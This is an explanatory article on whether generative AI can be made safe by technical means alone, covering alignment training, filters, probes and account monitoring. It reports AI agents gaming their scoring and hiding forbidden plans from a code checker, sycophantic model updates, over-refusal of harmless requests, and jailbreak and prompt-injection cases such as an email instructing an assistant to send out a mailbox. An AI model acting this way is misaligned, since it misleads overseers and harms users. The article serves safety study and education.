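# Whether generative AI can be made safe by technical means alone

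## What the question asks and which measures it covers

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Examples include the chatbots ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, and the image generator Midjourney. People use these systems to write letters, do homework and program computers. The systems sometimes produce harmful material, such as dangerous medical advice or a faked nude picture of a real person. Developers try to prevent this by technical means, training their models to decline certain requests and putting filters around them. People disagree about whether such measures can be enough, partly because they often mean different things by "safe".

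### How a model produces an answer

A generative AI model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers called weights, arranged in layers. The prompt enters as numbers, and each layer transforms them and passes the result on until the last layer produces an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers show a network examples while an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. For a text model, the first stage of training consists mostly of predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

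A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, including text its developer would object to. Alignment training then makes its answers fit the developer's intended standards, largely by rewarding answers that reviewers prefer. Safety tuning is the part of alignment training that deals with harmful requests and sensitive subjects.

A chatbot contains no line of code that forbids it to help a burglar. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, in which programmers specify the behaviour directly. Programmers make mistakes, but the software is largely predictable in normal use. With a trained model, nobody can reliably predict the behaviour on a new input, even one that closely resembles the training examples. When developers find a fault, they have no faulty rule to correct, so they usually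 train the model further and then check whether anything else has changed.

There is also chance in every answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

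Suppose a model answering a borderline request has a 90% chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of opening with "Sure" (the numbers are invented). If it opens with "Sure", it computes the rest of the reply as a continuation of that word. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds by raising them to the power 1/T. The odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" stay at 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and become 81 to 1 at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Chatbots seldom run at zero because variety is useful.

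Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for safety by putting 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run and alter. Each prompt ran 20 times, with five random starting points at each of four temperatures, and another AI model graded every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the grade changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5 to 12 per cent, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the grader.

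The headline figure probably overstates the problem for the most serious requests. Nearly nine in ten requests to reproduce copyrighted text counted as unstable, the highest share of any category, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. The models tested are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Still, for one of them, a single test matched the verdict from repeated runs only 92.5 per cent of the time, so one refusal is weaker evidence than it seems that a model will consistently refuse that prompt.

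### One prompt on its way through a chatbot

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to prevent harmful output. Some safeguards are part of the model, and others are part of the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content.

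Someone might ask a hosted chatbot (one that runs on the provider's computers) which household cleaners should never be mixed. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but a very few may want to cause harm, and they can use exactly the same words.

Developers can apply the earliest safeguard months before a user asks a question, by removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and sorting the data is expensive and prone to error. Removing information about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix would be self-defeating, because people need the same information to avoid the danger.

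Alignment training acts next, by shaping whether the model answers, answers with a caution or declines. The subject of a request is rarely enough to determine which response is right. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical or political talk of violence from talk that is moving towards a threat. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation for online crisis support, on how Claude should handle conversations about self-harm, where a flat refusal may be the wrong response. If training makes the model too cautious, it also refuses the person with the bathroom to clean. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is a persistent drawback of most of the measures described below.

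Before release, developers also red-team the system, which means that people or programs try to make it fail. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists tests that use clear violations of the company's usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Developers can use the results to see where to retrain the system or add another barrier, but testing doesn't block anything by itself.

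The model receives the question about cleaners together with the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that often contains policy. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can impose stricter limits. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests restricting customers to a limited set of prompts, or to documents that the company already has. A furniture shop's assistant built that way would not be able to answer questions about bleach, including harmless ones.

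An input filter checks the user's prompt. A filter, or classifier, is a separate program, often an AI model, that examines prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic runs several filters at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. If one flags a message, the system can add instructions to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A more mechanical check compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture with databases of known child sexual abuse material. An output filter checks the answer, and can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt.

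Account monitoring looks for patterns across exchanges, since a long series of related questions from one account might indicate misuse that a single question about cleaners would not. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can warn users or close their accounts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI sends conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others to human reviewers, who may inform the police. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a similar combination of prompt checks, classifiers and human experts, and acknowledges that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof".

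Many of these measures depend on the provider running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and has no account for the provider to monitor. The effects of training data selection and alignment training remain in the weights, but further training can undo the alignment, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Who wants the harmful output

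Harmful output arises in quite different situations, and Rescorla separates them by asking whether anyone is acting maliciously and, if so, who.

Sometimes neither the user nor the provider wants the harmful output. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, suggested that people eat rocks and use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. More serious cases include chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. Because users and providers both want these faults fixed, complaints and ordinary testing expose many of them. But Rescorla doubts that developers can remove the risk entirely, because human experience is so varied and it is hard to correct one behaviour without disturbing others.

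In other cases the user wants the harmful output and the provider does not. For example, a man might find a neighbour's holiday photograph online and ask an image generator to undress her. Rescorla describes this happening on a large scale with Grok, an image tool built into the social network X that did not effectively restrict explicit pictures. When a provider does try to restrict them, users can rephrase their requests and try again. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests. The boundary between jailbreaking and honest use is blurry, because people whose harmless requests are refused also try again with more insistent wording.

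In a jailbreak the user is the adversary, but in prompt injection a third party targets the user by planting text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message tells the assistant to send the contents of the mailbox elsewhere. This works because the user's request and the email reach the model as a single stream of text. Rescorla cites the discovery in 2025 of 18 academic papers on a preprint site with hidden instructions to give a positive review, though it is unclear how often those succeeded. Safety tuning against harmful requests is of limited help here, since forwarding an email is an ordinary thing to ask for.

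A low failure rate in one of these situations is thus poor evidence about the others. A model that almost never volunteers bad advice may still give way to a patient user, and one that withstands the patient user may obey a line in an email. (Rescorla also discusses malicious providers. No safeguard helps much when the company that installs it is the one to fear, and the question here assumes a provider that is at least trying.)

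### What "safe" can mean

On the strictest reading, a safe system never produces harmful output, whatever anyone types. By that standard, technical means alone cannot make generative AI safe today. Rescorla states that nobody presently knows how to eliminate the risk, and sees theoretical reasons why it may be impossible. A developer could eliminate it with a program that refuses everything or chooses among replies written in advance, but few people would find such a program useful. The strict reading also requires a definition of "harmful". The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a family that is divided over euthanasia for a dying uncle and asks a chatbot how to weigh in. People disagree about the right answer, so they will also disagree about whether the system failed.

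Engineers usually mean something more modest by "safe", a failure rate low enough for the use. A recipe assistant doesn't have to meet the same standard as one that can move money. By this definition, technical measures may well be enough for some products, and the relevant evidence is how often they fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. It also finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. Rescorla expects that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with tools such as email or a browser, will need years to reach an acceptable level. Measuring a failure rate doesn't establish whether it is acceptable, and a rate that looks negligible for one conversation can still mean many failures across millions of them.

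A third reading is about serious harm in the world. Text and pictures do damage mostly through what people do with them, so the output alone doesn't determine the harm. The advice about glue is harmless to a reader who ignores it, while an accurate account of the weak points in a country's plans against biological attack is useful to teachers and officials but also to an attacker. Harm can also occur when every safeguard on a hosted chatbot works, because the person responsible used an open-weight model instead. Rescorla concludes that defences against chemical and biological weapons will largely have to be physical, such as controls on the materials. On this reading, technical means alone are not enough, though they can still reduce the damage. For example, he thinks effective rules on mainstream platforms could significantly cut the volume of fake explicit imagery.

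Two people can therefore agree on all the figures and give opposite answers. If a filter stops most attacks but lets one through, one person may call the product safe enough while the other considers it unsafe because of that attack.

### What "alone" leaves out

In this report, technical means are measures that a developer, or a company building on its model, can put into the product: training, filters, instructions, monitoring and software that estimates a user's age. "Alone" excludes legal duties and limits on access (who may use a system and what the system may access). It also excludes supervision by a parent, a teacher or an employee who checks the answers, and education, including AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems do, how they fail and how to judge their answers.

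The boundary between technical and other measures is not sharp. Parental controls are software that lets a parent limit a child's use of a product or receive alerts about it, but they do little unless a parent turns them on and reads the alerts. Account monitoring may end up involving a human reviewer and the police. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that a few jurisdictions are turning some of companies' voluntary practices into legal requirements. As a rough test, a measure is technical if it still works when nobody outside the company does anything. Denying an email assistant access to the mailbox passes this test but seems like a different kind of remedy, because it limits the damage the model can do without making the model less prone to error.

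The main positions differ on how much technical measures can contribute to safety. Some developers and researchers focus on the model itself, because they expect standards it has learned well to apply in every conversation. Advocates of filters expect any single barrier to fail sometimes and want several, so that one catches what another misses. Security engineers such as Rescorla advise designers of AI agents to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. Others hold that safety depends on how people use a model, and that the same model can be fit for one job and unfit for another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends measures beyond the model, with resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Another group relies on parents and teachers, who know the child using the model and can notice things that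 never appear in a prompt. Supporters of legal duties argue that developers and schools will take enough care only when someone can hold them to account.

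## The case for training models to behave safely

Alignment training changes the answer itself, which its supporters see as its main advantage over safeguards outside the model. A filter mostly blocks a reply or lets it through. A model receives the whole conversation, and training can teach it to write a reply that helps a worried carer but is of little use to someone planning an overdose. Products built on the model also keep much of this behaviour, so a company that makes a homework helper gets much of the same caution without writing its own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the most capable model the company has widely released, describes alignment as "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model, with monitoring as a further layer.

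### How training rewards an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How many of these painkillers would be too many?" The person might be a carer with a badly printed label, a nursing student, or somebody thinking of suicide. The model could refuse, answer in full by describing a fatal overdose in detail, or give a safe partial answer. In the partial answer, it would tell the person to keep to the maximum on the label, warn that an overdose can do serious damage before anyone feels ill, say to call emergency services immediately if someone has taken too many, and ask whether the person is all right.

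The simplest way to teach the partial answer is to have people write it. In supervised training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token the person wrote, given the tokens before it. After enough examples, similar answers become more likely for other drugs. But the model also learns the writers' bad habits, so if they refused every question that mentioned an overdose, it will tend to refuse the carer. Writing good answers is also slow. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

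Comparing two answers is quicker than writing one, and it tells the algorithm something about bad answers as well as good ones. Raters see a pair of answers and choose the better. The developer then trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

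so a lead of two points means that A should win about 88 per cent of the time. Next, the algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β × log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it before this stage. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Developers include it because the reward model predicts raters' judgments imperfectly. Without the penalty, the algorithm tends to find strange text that scores highly but that no rater would like.

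In the formula's exact solution, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), so training multiplies the original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

So a great deal depends on what earns a reward. Safety training used to reward only refusals for prompts classed as harmful and only full help for prompts classed as harmless. The painkiller question fits neither group. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which grades the answer instead of the question and multiplies its safety score by its helpfulness score. The table applies that rule to the painkiller question, with invented scores and starting probabilities.

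| Answer | Safety × helpfulness | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Full compliance | 0.0 × 1.0 | 0.0 | 60% | 36% | 0.3% |
| Safe partial answer | 1.0 × 0.7 | 0.7 | 20% | 49% | 99.5% |

Because the scores multiply, the full answer's usefulness can't make up for its danger, and the refusal scores low despite being harmless. With a strong penalty (β = 0.5), the model keeps its original habits, and more than a third of its answers still comply in full. With a weak penalty, nearly all its answers are partial and safe, although full compliance doesn't quite reach zero. The same method would also train a model to meet a bad standard. If overcautious graders gave the refusal 0.8 for helpfulness, the model with the weak penalty would refuse almost three times in four.

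Human graders are also expensive and inconsistent, which is one reason developers turned to written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model draft an answer, criticise the draft against a principle from a short list, and rewrite it, then trained the model on the rewrites. Next, an AI model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human preferences about harm. For the painkiller question, a principle such as "prefer the answer a careful pharmacist would give" would favour the partial answer. Outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles more easily than thousands of separate human judgments. However, the grading model may misapply a principle in the same way thousands of times.

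A model trained like this still has to infer the standard from examples of good answers. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), taught models the safety policy itself. They gave a model the policy's text, had it reason about which parts applied to a request, and used a second model to select the best reasoning and answers. They then trained on these examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the model learned to recall the relevant rules unaided. A further round of training rewarded answers that followed the policy. Before answering the painkiller question, such a model can work out that the user has stated no intention, that label information is acceptable but a description of a fatal overdose is not, and that the wording could be a sign of distress. Guan and colleagues found that their models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless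 requests.

### What developers measured in 2026

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the filters used in deployment, so most of the results reflect what training achieved. The main measure is the share of answers that do not break the company's safety policy. The prompts resemble real conversations, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic. On every set of prompts, Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better. Sol's scores, which OpenAI published in August, ranged from 76.5 per cent for gore to 99.7 per cent for non-violent crime, with 93.4 per cent for self-harm.

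The trade-off is clearer in biology. On the most serious requests, 0.2 per cent of Astra's answers were unsafe, against 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, the share fell from 8.9 to 3 per cent. But over-refusal of harmless biology questions doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on both kinds of error across its tests as a whole. That may well be right, but someone who asks only harmless biology questions could reasonably disagree.

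An outside test by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gave less flattering results. With its safeguards switched on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. Some of the difference from OpenAI's own figures must come from the choice of questions and the definition of a failure, and SecureBio had noted when testing the earlier model that unrefused answers can vary a good deal in risk. Still, a rate of 99.8 per cent on a company's own test shouldn't be read as a rate for biology in general.

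The largest change was in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI used attacking models to build a fixed set of hostile prompts and recorded how often each model withheld unsafe help, again without filters. The rate rose from 10.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.2 per cent for Astra on the most serious biological requests, and from 59 to 91.5 per cent on cyberattacks. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because the attacking models were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, which makes it less likely that Astra simply learned to recognise the test. In separate searches for new techniques, the company's testers found further jailbreaks that produced help with attacks on software, and the company added protections against them.

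Anthropic uses a similar pair of measures. Its harmless response rate is the share of rule-breaking requests that get a harmless reply, and it separately counts refusals of innocent requests, or over-refusals. Anthropic put the harmless response rate at 98.76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on a model from February 2026, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.04 per cent for harmless requests that came with plenty of context. These figures leave little room for improvement on simple, one-message tests, and newer models are not always better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that over-refusal is rare but that the harmless response rate is slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model improved on biological weapons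 but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

The old trade-off between helping and refusing is easiest to see in computer security, where attackers and defenders make similar requests. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, in coding tests a few months earlier, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

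Together, the documents support the claim that training can make both errors rare in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about whether the answers help people, because a reply to the painkiller question could count as safe if it followed policy but offered no help to someone in danger.

### Automating the search for fixes

Much of the cost of alignment training comes from finding out what works, because each attempted fix requires another round of training and checking. If AI systems could do this search reliably, developers could fix many more faults, and the case for relying on training would be considerably stronger. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent had reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak. A much larger experiment followed in August.

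Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result for the others to build on. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions.

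The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75 per cent of its gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the study combined the gains using a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no gain. The study also rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

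All ten faults became less common, but by very different amounts. The best method closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), 82 per cent for deception, 67 per cent for jailbreaks and only 26 per cent for sycophancy. Mitigating all ten faults therefore did not mean solving them. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and they largely held up in simulated conversations of up to five turns. When the agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, which is a reason for caution about any safety score that a developer has trained towards.

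Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers produced 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, a little above the figure in the paper, and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

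The contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It seems fairer to call it a result about price and volume, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Perhaps more surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

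In a smaller trial that was closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5's method used only about 2,400 examples. If the result holds up, good alignment training may need less data than developers have assumed, though the trial measured only the ten chosen faults.

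Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Mostly, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that checked their code. None of these attempts became a reported result. A more basic limit is that the method needs a test for the fault, so nobody can use it on a fault that nobody has noticed. The study also did not check whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks.

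### Where trained behaviour has given way

Critics have long suspected that safety tuning barely changes the underlying model, and a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues provided good evidence for this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared aligned models with their unaligned originals, token by token, and found that on harmful requests the two differed mainly in the first few tokens. Training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal, so once an attack got past those first words, the model often continued much as the original would have. This also helps explain why a small amount of further training can remove safety tuning from an open-weight model.

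To repair this weakness, Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin badly and then turn into a refusal. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, this cut the success rate of attacks on the opening words from around half to under 5 per cent. Zou and colleagues, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), instead targeted the model's internal activity, training models to break off harmful content wherever in an answer it arises. Models that reason about a policy before answering also depend less on the first word of the reply. Astra's jailbreak results suggest that the 2024 finding is a poor description of the strongest current models. The weakness still needs watching, though, because Anthropic recorded a small decline in Sonnet 5's resistance to this type of attack.

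Long conversations are a harder problem for safety training. In August 2025 OpenAI stated, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. This weakness is serious because the people most at risk may be the ones who talk to a chatbot for hours. A likely cause is that developers have done most of their training and testing on short conversations, which may look very little like one with two hundred messages.

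OpenAI responded with both more training and changes to the system. It began to send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, and it worked with more than 170 mental health specialists on how ChatGPT should reply. It reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that the updated GPT-5 kept to the desired behaviour more than 95 per cent of the time in difficult long conversations. That is the company's own measure, and one failure in twenty would still be a lot in conversations about suicide.

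OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, and reports significant gains. It ran the same prompts with a separate safeguard that collects warning signs from several conversations and supplies them to the model. Training can teach a model to respond to a pattern, but the developer has to make sure that the model's input contains the pattern.

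The remaining objection concerns what happens when developers adjust a model that already works. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and went along with bad ideas and angry feelings so readily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, and the new reward weakened the effect of the existing one that had limited flattery. In the formula above, r had changed, and the algorithm optimized the model for the new r.

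Supporters of training can fairly answer that OpenAI found the cause and could correct it, and that developers now know to check for side effects. In the trial with Opus 4.8, for instance, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made one of the ten faults significantly worse while improving another. But such a check covers only the faults on the list. Before the April release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but the company went ahead because it had no specific test for flattery. It has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a release.

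In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI changed the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and for about 16 hours it produced antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. The company blamed outdated instructions supplied to the model, including one not to fear offending people, and said the underlying model was not at fault. If so, this was not a failure of retraining, though critics often mention it alongside such failures. It is still a problem for the case for training, because a model with well-learned standards should keep to them when its instructions are careless. Instructions can also make a model safer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own site, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than when customers used the model without a system prompt.

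## The case for filters and layers of safeguards

When a developer retrains a model, a separate filter stays as strict as it was. The 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering. If it had also made the model more willing to help with weapons, a weapons filter would still have checked its answers. Advocates of filters can accept the theoretical arguments that no safeguard will ever be perfect. They claim that imperfect safeguards can still make serious misuse rare and difficult if an attacker has to get past several with different faults, usually many times, on an account that the provider can close. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice matters little if the next slice covers it.

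### What a filter checks

A filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A developer can therefore make a filter's detection rate look excellent by letting it block more harmless requests, or the reverse, so a detection rate means little without the share of harmless requests blocked at the same threshold.

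An input filter runs before the model answers, so it has to predict what the answer will contain. Chatbots display their answers as they produce them, so an output filter has to score unfinished text. It updates that score after each token and cuts the reply off when the score gets too high, but it can't take back the words already on the screen.

Some answers can't be judged safe or harmful without seeing the question. "Add it slowly and keep it cold" could come from a custard recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. An exchange filter therefore scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

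Another kind of detector checks the model's internal activity instead of its words. As a model processes a conversation, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which reflect, among other things, what the text is about. A linear probe is a very small program that learns which patterns of activations accompany harmful content:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chatbot has already computed the activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computation for one mid-sized open-weight model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate filter model. OpenAI has also adopted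 detectors of this general kind. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they cover sensitive subjects in the two larger GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it builds its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the filters should allow and block. For example, the constitution allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone purify a restricted chemical. The company's summary, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the simpler example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

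A language model with no safety training then wrote prompts and answers for every category on the list. Software translated and paraphrased them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another process generated new attacks. Sharma and colleagues added harmless questions and trained an input filter and an output filter on the whole collection. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real users to make such requests. The list of permitted subjects does much to limit over-refusal, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to flag all chemistry.

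To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions, even when an answer half as detailed as an unguarded model's counted as a success. Nine reports got past six questions at that standard. One report seemed to succeed completely, but investigators traced the result to a software fault that released some text after the output filter had flagged it.

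The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. A filter that blocks so many requests ought to be hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, on smaller models and for chemical weapons only. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference small enough to be chance, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed for an answer, and it cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. People usually quote these figures, often next to the 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but the human testers attacked the prototype. The researchers used only automated tests on the practical version, so the study never showed one system with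 both the human-tested strength and the low refusal rate.

A public challenge in February 2025 came closer to a real test. For a week, anyone could try to get a version of Claude guarded by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the attempt. No one got past all eight in the first five days. Then four participants did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

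Anthropic points out that the challenge helped the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but a safeguard that a motivated stranger can defeat within a week still needs other safeguards to back it up, and advocates of layers would agree.

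### When a second layer helps

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful attempts (the numbers are invented). The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only 1 per cent of attempts get through both. But suppose the filters learned from the same examples and share a blind spot, so that neither can recognise 8 per cent of attempts, and their other misses happen by chance. Each filter still misses 10 per cent on its own, so testing them separately would not reveal the blind spot. Together they let through just over 8 per cent, and the second filter adds little protection.

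| | One filter | Two filters, independent failures | Two filters, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that get through | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through | 88% | 18% | 81% |

The bottom row assumes an attacker who keeps trying at random. Real attackers notice what works, and one who finds the shared blind spot can use it every time. Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as normal.

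Some evidence shows where real filters fall between these cases. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different safeguards switched on. Without any safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 16 per cent. The figure was probably this low because participants had often changed the questions' meaning to get them through. Safety training reduced it only to 14 per cent. Adding the input filter cut it to 2 per cent, and adding the output filter cut it to 0.5 per cent. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of what the input filter had missed, so their blind spots can't have overlapped completely. However, these results come from the prototype with the 44 per cent refusal rate, and the red-teamers had not designed their attacks for each combination of safeguards.

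Account monitoring differs from filters because it limits how often someone can try. With unlimited attempts, the attacker facing two independent filters, who has a 1 per cent chance of success each time, will almost certainly get through eventually. If each blocked attempt also carries a one in ten chance that the provider closes the account, the attacker has only about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before the account is closed. Opening new accounts would improve the odds, but it takes effort and creates another pattern for the provider to look for.

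Causing harm may also require many successful requests. Building a weapon is a long process, and a beginner would need reliable help at most stages. In a rough calculation, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the level their best red-teamer reached. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. OpenAI makes the same argument about cyberattacks, which can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attack takes far more effort and the model's answers get worse.

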